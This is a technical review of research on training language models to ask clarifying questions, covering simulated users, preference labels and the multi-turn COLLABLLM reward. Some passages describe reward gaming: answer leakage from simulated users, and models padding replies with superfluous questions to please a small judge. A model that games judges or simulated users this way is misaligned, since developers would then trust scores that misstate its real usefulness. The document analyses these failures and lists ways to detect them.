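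### When the simulated user gives wrong answers

A simulated user that misstates its intent has the opposite effect, because good questions then go unrewarded. Li and colleagues normally use GPT-4o as the simulated user. To see how much this choice matters, they repeated the training with two smaller open models in that role, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and gave them the same information about the user's intent.

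They also read the smaller models' replies in eight ambiguous cases from PACIFIC. The 7B model's replies were consistent with the user's intent in all eight, and the 3B model's in only one. In one case the policy asked "Which period?" and the user meant the first to the second quarter, but the 3B model replied "Fiscal Year 2019". Its instructions contain almost exactly those words as an example of a good reply, so it may have copied them.

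| Simulated user | F1 of final answers | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 46% | 13% |

The 7B model worked almost as well as GPT-4o, so a developer doesn't necessarily need the most expensive simulator. With the 3B model, the policy asked about half as many of the ambiguous questions. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation. Their reward for a question depends on whether the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely, and a wrong reply can make it less likely even when the question was sensible.

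If the 3B model also played the user during testing, its wrong replies could have lowered the F1 score even if using it in training did no harm. Wrong replies during testing don't explain as easily why the policy asked fewer questions, because it decides whether to ask its first question before it sees any reply.

An audit of eight cases can expose a simulator that is nearly always wrong, but it can't show that a simulator is reliable. A simulated user that gives wrong replies 30% of the time would pass the audit about 6% of the time. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so the small differences between GPT-4o and the 7B model mean little.

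### Answer leakage

Leakage occurs when the simulated user's reply gives away the answer. Real people who ask when a film came out don't know the date, so a question that gets the simulated user to reveal it would be useless with them. Zhang and colleagues guard against this in testing by rejecting replies that contain the target answer.

That filter only catches the exact string. One test question is when the *Sea of Monsters* film came out, and the target is "August 7, 2013". The trained model asked whether the user meant the one released in 2013 or 2022, and GPT-4 replied "The one released in 2013." The reply passes the filter because it doesn't contain the full date, but it confirms the year. The model then gave the right date, whereas a model that answered directly had said March 2010.

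Leakage could help to explain why asking first improved answers even on questions with only one recorded answer, where there should be nothing to clarify. On these questions, asking first raised the F1 score from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2, from 31.2 to 42.9 for Llama 3 and from 26.1 to 40.7 for Gemma. These gains of 12 to 15 points are as large as the gains of 11 to 13 points on ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the correct answer even when the request is clear.

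Some of their examples support this. When someone asked for the release date of *God's Not Dead 3*, the model asked which of the three films they meant. GPT-4, simulating the user, replied that the question was about the release date on all platforms. This reply gave no hint of the date, yet the model then answered correctly, while the direct answer had been wrong. Spelling out the topic may have helped the model recall the fact. The comparison also involves two answering models, one trained to answer directly and one trained to answer after a clarification, and the second may simply be better.

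Preference training raised Llama 2's score on the clear questions from 31.0 to 38.3 when it asked first. The answering model was the same and chance can't easily explain the gain, so the clarifying questions must have become more useful. On a clear request, they can only help by improving the model's recall or by drawing hints from the simulated user. The training labels don't distinguish between the two, since they favor whichever question leads to a correct final answer. Only about 10% of NQ-Open's training questions have several distinct recorded answers, so in most cases there was just one simulated user to satisfy.

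Leakage therefore probably accounts for some of the gain, and it may also have inflated the gain on ambiguous questions. To help measure it, a developer could replace every reply to a question about a clear request with "Please just answer". This should remove the benefit from hints but keep any benefit to recall from the question alone. A developer could also give the simulated user only the intended question, as Li and colleagues do.

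### Held-out simulators and audits

Training and testing with different simulated users makes exploitation easier to detect, provided that they don't share the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues switch simulated users for testing, but both users know the answer, so the switch would not reveal a leak. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the same principle without training. Their assistant plans its questions with one user model and is tested with a different simulated user. They also tested the assistant with an inattentive simulated user and found it reasonably robust.

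A developer could also alternate between several simulated users during training, so that a trick that works on only one of them earns less reward on average. The training projects described here each used one simulated user per run, so their results don't show how much this would help.

Researchers can audit the simulated user's replies directly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their simulated user agreed with human annotators on whether to accept an assistant's answer in 72 of 89 cases. Pranav M R and colleagues had a language model record which hidden details the simulated user's replies contained and whether the assistant had asked for them, using 667 replies to each of their two trained assistants.

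The assistant trained with a patient user received only 1% of the details without asking. It had asked for 18% specifically and for 81% by topic, naming the object or aspect but not the property. The other assistant received 3% without asking. Pranav M R and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistants earned their scores mostly by asking and didn't simply exploit the simulated user.

In the same audit, 31% of the simulated user's replies to the first assistant contained two or more hidden details, although the simulator's instructions call for one at a time. Training had also made the questions 22 to 37 words longer, and the assistant may have learned that a broad question brings in several details at once. This would be a problem only if real people answered such questions more narrowly, and someone asked to describe a background may well mention several things. The untrained assistant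 was not audited, so it is unclear whether training made replies with several details more common. The judge was the same Gemini model that played the user, so it may share some of the simulator's mistakes.

### Symptoms to look for

A developer can look for these signs in the training conversations and test results:

- The policy asks nearly identical questions on unrelated tasks. Score it again with a simulated user that refuses to answer vague questions.
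- The reward keeps rising in training, but the score drops when a different model or prompt plays the user.
- Replies contain more and more details per question, or details that the policy never asked about.
- Asking improves the results on requests that were already clear. Replace the replies with neutral ones and see whether the improvement remains.
- Questions offer a choice between possible final answers, such as two release dates, that a real user wouldn't know.
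- Replies repeat distinctive words from the target answer that appear in neither the request nor the question.
- The policy asks less and less about ambiguous requests, although its questions seem sensible. Compare a sample of the replies with the hidden intent.
- The policy's own messages contain the user's side of the conversation, or text copied from its instructions.

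## Judging a question by the answer it leads to one exchange later

With tasks and a simulated user, a developer can score a question by running the shortest conversation in which it could help. The model asks, the user replies, and the model answers. Zhang and colleagues compare the answers that users end up with in such conversations to create training labels, which they call double-turn preferences.

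### From simulated replies to preference pairs

For each training request, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions. A second model, trained to answer straight away, supplies one direct answer.
2. The simulated user replies to each question *k* times, once for every recorded answer, each standing for a different user.
3. A third model reads the request, the question and the reply, and writes a final answer for each user.
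4. The program scores each question by the share of users who get the answer they expected. It scores the direct answer in the same way, except that every user gets the same text.
5. It ranks the candidates by score. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer ranks higher.
6. It forms pairs from the ranking, with the higher candidate as the preferred reply, and trains the model on them with DPO.

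The score of a question $q$ is

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{EM}(\hat{y}_i, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expects, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer that user gets, and EM (exact match) is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise.

For the three users who ask when *Dune* came out, meaning the novel (1965), David Lynch's film (1984) or Denis Villeneuve's (2021), the candidates might turn out like this:

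| Candidate | Novel reader gets | Lynch viewer gets | Villeneuve viewer gets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The novel, Lynch's film or Villeneuve's?" | 1965 | 1984 | 2021 | 3/3 |
| "The novel or a film?" | 1965 | 2021 | 2021 | 2/3 |
| "The latest film or something older?" | 1965 | 1965 | 2021 | 2/3 |
| Direct answer: "2021" | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 | 1/3 |
| "In which country?" | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 | 1/3 |
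| "Do you mean the science-fiction story?" | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 | 1/3 |
| "The board game or the video game?" | 1992 | 1992 | 1992 | 0/3 |

Seven candidates make 21 pairs, but two are ties between questions and carry no preference, which leaves 19. The direct answer loses to the three questions that separate the users and beats the other three questions, two of them only because of the tie-breaking rule. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to ask which *Dune* the user means and less likely to ask about the country.

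The tie-breaking rule works like a small penalty on every question. With three users, scores move in steps of 1/3, so subtracting any amount between 0 and 1/3 from each question's score would give the direct answer the same rank. The rule therefore discourages only questions that help nobody. A question that helps one more of the three users still beats the direct answer, although it interrupts all three.

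When a request has only one recorded answer, every score is 0 or 1. A correct direct answer then beats every clarifying question. If the direct answer is wrong, any clarifying question that leads to the right answer beats it, even though there was nothing to clarify. Most of NQ-Open's training questions have only one recorded answer, so most of the labels depend on whether the model got the fact right without the extra exchange rather than on whether the request was ambiguous.

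### What the labels improved

The three base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, are small and old, so their scores matter mainly as the approach's first results. Zhang and colleagues chose the versions without instruction tuning because the tuned ones had already been trained on all of NQ-Open. They fine-tuned the models with supervision on GPT-4's clarifying questions, then ran DPO with labels from about 64,600 other NQ-Open questions and tested the models on AmbigQA's 1,960 test questions.

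They ranked the same candidate questions in three ways. The first used Starling, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The second used the summed likelihood of the users' expected answers after their replies. The third used the exact-match score above. For each base model, every version that always asks used the same answering model, so differences between those versions come from the questions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on the whole test set.

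| Training | Model turns | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised training only | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, likelihood labels | 2 | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, supervised training only | 1.12–1.43 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
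| Asks or answers, double-turn labels | 1.56–1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Llama 3 scored slightly lower with the single-turn reward model than with supervised training alone, while double-turn labels raised its score by 5 points. Across the three models, double-turn labels beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The direct answerer still fell short when it could guess several times. When the researchers sampled 20 answers from it and kept as many of the most common ones as there were recorded answers, Llama 3 scored only 24.7.

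Looking ahead may not explain the whole gain. The double-turn labels use the recorded answers, which are not available to the reward model, so they would have an advantage even if looking ahead did not help. The likelihood labels also use the recorded answers and look ahead, yet on Llama 2 they did slightly worse than the reward model. One possible reason is that a right answer can become more likely without becoming the most likely one. If a user's reply raises the probability of the right date from 10% to 40% while a wrong date stays at 50%, the question gets a higher likelihood score, but the user still gets the wrong date.

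Zhang and colleagues suspect that single-turn raters prefer guesses to questions. The comparison also leaves this unresolved, because the reward model in these runs ranked questions only against other questions, not against answers.

### Learning when to ask

A model that asks every time gets the best score but interrupts people who were clear. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another version in which the direct answer is a candidate alongside the six questions and the tie-breaking rule applies. With Llama 3, this version asked on 57% of the test questions and scored 29.1, well below the 36.5 of the version that always asks.

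Some loss was inevitable, because questions helped on average and this version asked fewer of them. But the loss was larger than that. Suppose a developer took the Llama 3 that always asks and the Llama 3 that always answers, and picked between them at random so that 57% of users got a question. The expected score would be

$$0.57 \times 36.5 + 0.43 \times 24.8 \approx 31.5,$$

which is better than the 29.1 of the model that had learned to choose.

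For Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues also measured what happens when the combined model asks equally often but at random, which helps to separate the causes:

| Llama 2 setup | F1 |
|---|---|
| Specialist that always asks | 32.8 |
| Two specialists, asking on a random 56% (calculated as above) | 27.7 |
| Combined model, asking on a random 56% | 23.4 |
| Combined model, choosing when to ask | 24.3 |

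Asking less often lowered the score by about 5 points. Using one model for both jobs lowered it by another 4, presumably because that model wrote worse questions or worse direct answers. Its choice of when to ask recovered less than 1 point. Khebour and Krishnaswamy later addressed the loss from combining the jobs. They point out that when one model both decides and writes, correcting a bad decision also changes the weights used to write the question. Their method freezes the model that writes and trains only a small chooser, which picks between a question and an answer that are already written.

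The combined model did learn something about when to ask. Zhang and colleagues counted a direct answer as the right decision only if the question was unambiguous and the answer was correct. By that standard, Llama 2 decided correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choice at the same rate of asking. The rates need to match because only about a tenth of the test questions meet both conditions, so a model that always asked would score around 90%. Llama 3 and Gemma also beat random choice, by about 4 points each.

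Llama 2's decisions about when to ask matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% of random choice. A separate classifier trained on ambiguity labels reached 59.0%, but using it to decide when to ask made the final answers slightly worse (23.9 against 24.3). Zhang and colleagues conclude that their model asks when it can use the reply and otherwise doesn't, even if the request is ambiguous.

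That fits the labels, most of which came from requests with a single answer. The model seems to have learned to ask when its first answer would probably be wrong. Asking in those cases raises the score in simulation, though leaked hints may account for part of the gain.

### Learning from the best of ten conversations

Zhang and colleagues took the idea of likelihood labels from *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), which deals with open-ended requests such as how to prepare for a job interview. These requests have no single correct answer to match, so GPT-4 invents a persona for each simulated user and, knowing that persona, writes an ideal reply. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. The ideal reply to her question about job interviews advises her to check her internet connection, because the interview will probably be online. A model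 that has found out where Zara lives is more likely to give that advice.

The model in training, Mistral 7B Instruct, holds ten conversations with each simulated user, asking up to three questions in each. The program keeps the conversation

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\ \log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s),$$

where $t$ is the task, $s$ a conversation, $g$ the ideal reply and $p_{\text{base}}$ the probability under the original model. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the questions in that conversation and on the answer that the current model gives at the end. The improved model generates the next round of conversations. Since the scoring model never changes, the policy can't raise its score by simply learning to find the ideal replies more likely.

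After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. The training data had to include the final answers. When Andukuri and colleagues trained on the questions alone, the model lost its ability to answer and kept asking, and its win rate fell during training. When they trained on GPT-4's ideal replies instead of the model's own, the model began to make up facts about users, because those replies used details that the questions hadn't revealed. Its win rate ended at around 50%.

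Better questions account for only part of the 72% win rate. Andukuri and colleagues gave the trained model's conversations to the original model and had it write the answers. The win rate peaked at 57% and returned to 50% after the third round. Most of the improvement therefore came from the trained model making better use of what users had told it. The result also depended on which model played the user. With two smaller models, the best win rates were 65% and 62%.

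Unlike DPO, STaR-GATE trains only on good examples and discards the other nine conversations. It never compares asking a question with answering immediately, so it can't teach a model when a question is unnecessary. The ideal replies can also reward questions that don't help with the task. Zara's ideal reply mentions her love of sailing and some mysterious letters she has been receiving, so a question about her hobbies could earn credit in a conversation about job interviews.

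### Contrasting asking with answering

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, start from conversations in which people demonstrate when to ask. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), takes each assistant message as the preferred reply and has Gemini Ultra write a rejected one. If the original message asks a question, Gemini writes a direct answer, and if it gives an answer, Gemini writes a question.

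These pairs change during training. The model writes its own reply to the same history, and a classifier checks whether it asked or answered. If the reply takes the wrong action, it replaces the rejected one. If the action is right, the program continues the conversation with a simulated user until the model gives an answer. The whole simulated conversation becomes the preferred example if that answer is good enough, and the rejected one otherwise. DPO then updates the model.

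In one PACIFIC conversation, the user asked for the total liabilities of a company called IMFT, which the table listed as $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. A model with supervised training answered $909. The ACT model asked which year the user meant, was told 2018, and gave the right figure.

Chen and colleagues wanted a method that works with little data, so they trained Zephyr, a 7B model, on as few as 50 PACIFIC conversations. They measured timing with macro F1, which averages the F1 for asking and the F1 for answering, so that a model can't score well by never asking. Removing parts of the method showed what each contributes:

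| Training on 50 conversations | Timing (macro F1) | Answers after a question (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with the original pairs only | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT with the model's own replies, no simulation | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Training the model on its own replies improved its timing, meaning when it asked, the most. Chen and colleagues suggest that Gemini's rejected replies may be so unlike the model's own that the two are too easy to tell apart. Simulating how the conversation continues hardly changed the timing but raised the score for answers after a question by 7 points. That makes sense, because in ACT the human label determines whether the model should ask, and the simulated outcome mostly affects how useful the question is. In double-turn preferences the outcome determines both. ACT's advantage in timing over supervised fine-tuning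 also shrank with more data, to 89.6 against 86.9 at 250 conversations.

Relying on labels is a weakness when the labels are poor. On Abg-CoQA, where annotators often disagreed about which questions were ambiguous, ACT's macro F1 was 53.3 after 250 conversations. Ordinary DPO, trained on a stronger and a weaker Gemini model's replies without regard to whether they asked or answered, chose correctly between asking and answering 88.0% of the time, compared with 86.2% for ACT. But its macro F1 was 46.8, and a model that never asked would get exactly these two scores if 12% of the questions were ambiguous.

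### Limits, and what later work changed

Double-turn preferences allow only one question, so if the user answers "a film", the model can't ask which one. They also depend on answers short enough to match exactly, and when answers are that short, the model could list them all instead of asking, as with the three *Dune* dates. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains models to do this by rewarding the share of valid answers that a single reply covers. Listing every case works less well when each one needs its own essay or program.

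Another limitation is that the method uses separate models for asking and answering, while a deployed assistant normally does both. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two models by combining their weight updates, F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2, from 36.5 to 34.6 for Llama 3 and from 33.9 to 31.4 for Gemma. All three merged models still beat the versions trained with the single-turn reward model.

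A weak answering model can also distort the labels. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC. Before fine-tuning, both models almost never asked about ambiguous requests. Afterwards they asked about 68% and 71% of them, but when they asked, they reached the correct final answer only 28% and 18% of the time. Some of those failures came from asking about the wrong thing, because the simulated user then replied only that the question was irrelevant. In a double-turn comparison with one user, a sensible question followed by a wrong answer scores 0, the same as a wrong guess, and the tie-breaking rule then marks the guess as the better reply. That label is reasonable for a model that can't use the user's answer, but it becomes wrong once the model improves.

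Later methods credit each question separately, based on more of the conversation that follows it. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), a different team, start with real queries to a commercial assistant and remove details from them. Before training, a strong model writes several candidate questions at each point in the conversation, and a simulated user answers them. The method scores each question on the details it brings out and on how well the conversations that follow turn out. The model then learns by comparing candidates from the same point, without a simulated user running during training.

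They applied this method, DialogGRPO, to Qwen3.5-27B. The trained model asked questions in response to 88% of queries whose goal was unclear, 91% of those that also lacked details, and only 5% of complete ones. When a prompt encouraged the untrained model to ask, it did so for 38%, 47% and 43% of the same three groups, so it questioned complete queries about as often as vague ones. When the researchers removed the look-ahead part of the reward, the trained model recovered almost as many details per question, but its final answers covered less of what users wanted. On a scale from 0 to 1, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.58 when only the goal was unclear and from 0.67 to 0.60 when details were also missing.

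Larger models still need such training. In tests by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than any in the 2024 experiments, asked for clarification on only 5.1% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. Training with DialogGRPO on other data carried over only partly to AmbigQA, raising the share from 1.1% to 16.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 1.1% to 34.4% for Gemma3-27B.

Training on AmbigQA itself doesn't reliably teach a model when to ask, either. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to choose between asking, answering and giving several answers, with an adjustable penalty for each. On average, the model asked for clarification on 40% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the unambiguous ones.

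## Scoring a reply by simulating several future turns

When a user wants an article or a program, the benefit of an early question may not appear until several messages later, which is too late for double-turn preferences to capture it. COLLABLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, therefore simulates several more turns of each conversation before scoring it. The method can score any reply, including questions, drafts and suggestions.

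### What the reward contains

The multi-turn-aware reward of a reply $m$, written after history $h$ for a user with goal $g$, is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

Here $f$ is one way the conversation could continue, $P$ gives the probability that the model and the simulated user produce that continuation, and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. There are too many continuations to average over all of them, so the program samples a few and averages their scores.

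The conversation score has three parts. For a conversation $t$,

$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(\text{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t).$$

The first part measures task success. Extract pulls out the final result, such as the latest version of an article, and $S$ compares it with a reference solution $y_g$. The second part penalizes the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user has to read or write. In the third part, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how interactive the assistant was.

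The penalty rate $\lambda$ was 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths, so the penalty reaches its cap at 10,000 tokens in a document conversation and at 2,000 in a maths conversation. The untrained model's maths conversations averaged 3,400 tokens, a length at which extra text no longer increases the penalty.

The window, $w$, is the maximum number of turns in each continuation, where a turn is one user message and one reply. Wu and colleagues used $w = 2$ and three continuations per reply for all their tasks.

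### An example and its cost

Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech. Reply A is a complete speech, and reply B asks how long it should be and whether to keep it serious. The program continues the conversation three times from each reply. These scores are invented, with $\lambda$ = 0.0001:

| Continuation | Task success | Tokens | Penalty | Interactivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.30 | 2,600 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
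| A2 | 0.34 | 2,200 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A3 | 0.26 | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| B1 | 0.42 | 1,800 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| B2 | 0.36 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.16 |
| B3 | 0.30 | 2,200 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

Reply A averages 0.54, and reply B, the question, averages 0.99. Only 0.06 of B's 0.45 lead comes from a better speech. Another 0.06 comes from shorter conversations, and the remaining 0.33 comes from the judge's rating of how interactive the conversations were.

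Each continuation takes two calls to the simulated user, two to the assistant and one to the judge. With $n$ candidate replies and $s$ continuations of each, the number of model calls is about

$$n\,[1 + s(2w + 1)],$$

which gives 32 for this comparison. Judging the two replies without any look-ahead would take four. The document training set has 2,303 turns, so comparing two candidates at every turn would take about 74,000 calls. The later calls are also more expensive, since the models have to read a longer conversation.

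### From scores to training

Wu and colleagues generated 500 training conversations for each task, with GPT-4o as the assistant and GPT-4o-mini as the user. At each turn, they scored several candidate replies, kept the best, and carried on from the first turn of one of its simulated continuations. They then used the best replies for supervised fine-tuning and pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies for DPO.

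They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, in four ways. Two versions learned only from the stored conversations, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by offline DPO. The other two added online training, using PPO on the supervised version and online DPO on the offline DPO version. In online training, the model takes part in the simulations, so the scores reflect how well it can use the user's answers. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running COLLABLLM in an open-source training library, uses GRPO instead.

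The labels are noisy. In the document data, the preferred replies averaged 0.312 and the rejected ones 0.246, with standard deviations of about 0.1. Some gap would appear even between equally good replies, because the program labels whichever happened to score higher as preferred.

DPO has another problem here because each score is based on a single goal. In the folder example from earlier, 60% of the users who type "delete the old reports" mean the drafts. For those users, deleting the drafts immediately succeeds in every continuation, while asking succeeds 95% of the time and adds tokens. For the other 40%, deleting the drafts always fails. Asking is better by 0.35 on average, but if only success and length counted, 60% of the pairs would favor deleting. DPO uses only which reply scored higher, not by how much, so it would train the model to guess. PPO and GRPO use the size of the difference.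 Double-turn preferences avoid the problem by averaging over all the users who might have sent the request.

The two replies score almost the same when the guess is right, so the interactivity score would reverse many of those pairs. It would do so even for useless questions, as long as the judge rates them highly.

### Results on documents, code and maths

The evaluation used 100 articles from the website Medium, 600 programming problems and 200 hard competition maths problems. GPT-4o-mini again played the user. For documents, the task score was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the final text shares with the original article. For code it was the pass rate on tests, and for maths the share of correct answers. The prompted baseline is the same Llama model with instructions to ask questions and be proactive. All scores are out of 100.

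| Model | Documents | Code | Maths | Interactivity (documents / code / maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Untrained, prompted | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 / 42 / 58 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 / 41 / 52 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 / 47 / 50 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

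Wu and colleagues summarize this as 18.5% higher task performance and 46.3% higher interactivity. The 18.5% is the average of online DPO's relative gains over the prompted baseline, which were 5%, 18% and 32%. In absolute terms, online DPO gained 1.8 points of BLEU, 2 points on code and 4 on maths. The interactivity figure is slightly too high because its baseline for maths is the unprompted model's score of 44. With the prompted model's score of 46, the average gain is about 44%.

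The four-point gain on 200 maths problems is the difference between 25 correct answers and 33, which could easily be luck. However, all four trained versions beat the prompted baseline on all three tasks, which is harder to put down to chance, even though the versions share training data. Conversations also got 8% to 18% shorter. Some of the improvement may have come from imitating GPT-4o's replies, since the baselines had no such training.

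### Why interactivity rose more than task success

The gains look even more lopsided on the reward's own scale. For documents, online DPO raised BLEU by 0.018, cut the token penalty by about 0.018, and raised interactivity by 0.30. If the three parts were weighted as in the formula, interactivity made up almost 90% of the improvement in the reward. The actual weights may have been different, because the average scores in the document training data are lower than the formula would suggest. verl gives task success and interactivity a weight of 1 each, which the developer can change.

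Under its instructions, the judge can give the top interactivity rating only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and clearly addresses the user's needs, and it must ignore whether the final answer is correct. A model can therefore easily raise its score by asking more questions, even if it uses the answers poorly. In the results above, PPO had lower interactivity than online DPO on documents and code but produced better documents and code.

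A less worrying explanation is that BLEU misses much of what users care about. Two good articles on the same subject can share few phrases, so a document could fit the user's wishes much better with little change in BLEU. Llama 3.1 8B may also have asked good questions but been unable to use the answers well, as Su and Healey found with models of similar size. In a study with 201 people, participants were more satisfied with the trained model, so the interactivity gains weren't limited to a judge model's ratings.

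Later tests suggest that the judge's score is a poor guide to what a question achieves. In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained film recommenders and compared two replies to the same request for a comedy. The judge scored the replies similarly for interactivity, at 0.9 and 0.8. But the user's response to the first reduced the model's uncertainty about what to recommend by 1.73 bits, compared with 0.73 bits for the second.

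Even so, the COLLABLLM reward worked fairly well in that study. With DPO, it raised the share of simulated conversations that reached a film the user wanted, from 21.5% to 26.6% on one dataset and from 25.4% to 30.0% on another. Rewarding the drop in uncertainty worked somewhat better on both.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained COLLABLLM model on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. It was more interactive than the untrained Llama on all three, but the share of the user's wishes that its final results satisfied was 2 to 3 percentage points lower. In creative writing, for example, interactivity rose from 20.1 to 32.6 while satisfaction fell from 30.0% to 28.0%. The test was hard for a model that asks questions, because the simulated users had not yet worked out what they wanted and often couldn't answer. Two of the three tasks were also unlike anything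 in COLLABLLM's training.

Training against a judge can also lead a model to ask pointless questions. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which trains models to talk as people do, reports that models learned to get higher scores from a small judge model through tricks such as superfluous clarifying questions, overlong replies and needless repetition. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge that was not used in training. Wu and colleagues' interactivity results would be more convincing with a second judge that used different instructions.

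A model trained without an interactivity score may ask few questions. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for task success and a very small penalty for the user's effort. Questions made up 33% of the model's actions on writing tasks, 3% on coding and 0% on maths, where the request already stated the whole problem. When they added a bonus that kept the model trying all its options, it asked more often, but its task scores fell in all three areas.

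The choice of what to judge also affects qualities other than whether a model asks questions. Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026), in *CollabSciReM*, trained some models on scientific conversations with a COLLABLLM-style reward and others on the same data with added scores for justification, logic and novelty. With the COLLABLLM-style reward alone, Llama 3.1 8B's answers to graduate-level science questions shortened from 1,644 tokens to 479, and its accuracy rose from 22.6% to 30.0%. Its accuracy on questions that require applying theorems fell from 19.3% to 16.7%. A judge model preferred the version with the added scores in 65.3% of comparisons between conversations of similar length.

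### How far ahead to look

To test whether looking ahead helps, Wu and colleagues trained document-writing models with six different rewards. Three scored only the immediate reply, using a judge's rating of helpfulness, the task score alone, or all the parts of the COLLABLLM reward with $w = 0$. The other three used the full reward with windows of 1, 2 and 3. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than any of the immediate rewards. The comparison with $w = 0$ is the most informative, because only the look-ahead differs. Longer windows generally did better, and Wu and colleagues chose $w = 2$ to balance quality against computation.

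One of the paper's coding examples shows how the rewards can conflict. A user asks for a function that uses the NLTK library to split a text file into words. Reply A is complete code, but it puts everything in lowercase and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. The user later objects, and the final program is still wrong. Reply B asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors, and the resulting program passes every test.

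The helpfulness judge rated A higher, which looks more finished. On task score alone, both replies got zero because A's code was wrong and B had no code. Adding the length and interactivity scores put B slightly ahead, and simulating future turns put it far ahead, especially with windows of 2 and 3. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often immediate rewards favor the wrong reply.

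A fixed window can still be too short to capture the value of a question. Suppose a user wants a long article, and asking who will read it would raise the final score by 0.1, but only when the model writes the conclusion four turns later. The question adds 50 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.005. With $w = 4$, asking earns 0.095 more than not asking. With $w = 2$, the task score is the same whether or not the model asks, so asking earns 0.005 less.

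The same happens when a model needs several answers before it can start. After its first question, $w = 2$ leaves room for two more replies. If those are also questions, the simulated conversation ends without a result and the task score is zero, whereas a model that guessed would have a result to score. The image tasks described earlier hide up to 15 details, so careful questioning there would get a task score of zero for most of the conversation. Wu and colleagues' training conversations lasted about five turns on average, so a window of two covered much of a typical one.

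The interactivity score partly makes up for a short window by rewarding questions before their benefit shows. But it gives the same credit to a question that will matter in four turns and one that will never matter. A developer could instead have the model write its best attempt at the end of the window, so that the task score reflects what the model has learned so far.

Longer windows take more computation and give noisier scores, because more chance events separate the reply from the outcome. With three continuations, each extra turn adds six model calls per candidate. Bai and colleagues found no consistent advantage in looking further ahead. On one dataset, measuring the drop in uncertainty after one exchange led to a suitable film in 27.9% of conversations, compared with 27.0% when they measured it over the whole conversation. On the other dataset, the figures were 31.6% and 32.8%.

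### Does the reward measure cause and effect?

Wu and colleagues argue that their reward estimates the causal effect of a reply on the rest of the conversation. They contrast it with methods that score finished conversations, which they call correlational because a reply can appear in successful conversations without having caused the success.

Within the simulation, Wu and colleagues' causal interpretation is sound. The program takes one history, inserts reply A or reply B, and lets each conversation run. Apart from chance, only the reply differs, so the difference between the average scores estimates the effect of choosing B over A, as in a randomized experiment. Wu and colleagues appeal to front-door adjustment, which estimates effects from observational data when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. They don't need it, because the program sets the reply itself,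 and their formula is just an average over continuations.

The paper overstates its contrast with other methods. The contrast applies to learning from old chat logs, where assistants may have asked more questions about harder tasks and therefore seem to do worse when they ask. But the replies a model samples during reinforcement learning are also interventions, even if the program scores each conversation only at the end. Running several continuations from the same reply mainly makes the estimate more precise by averaging out luck later in the conversation.

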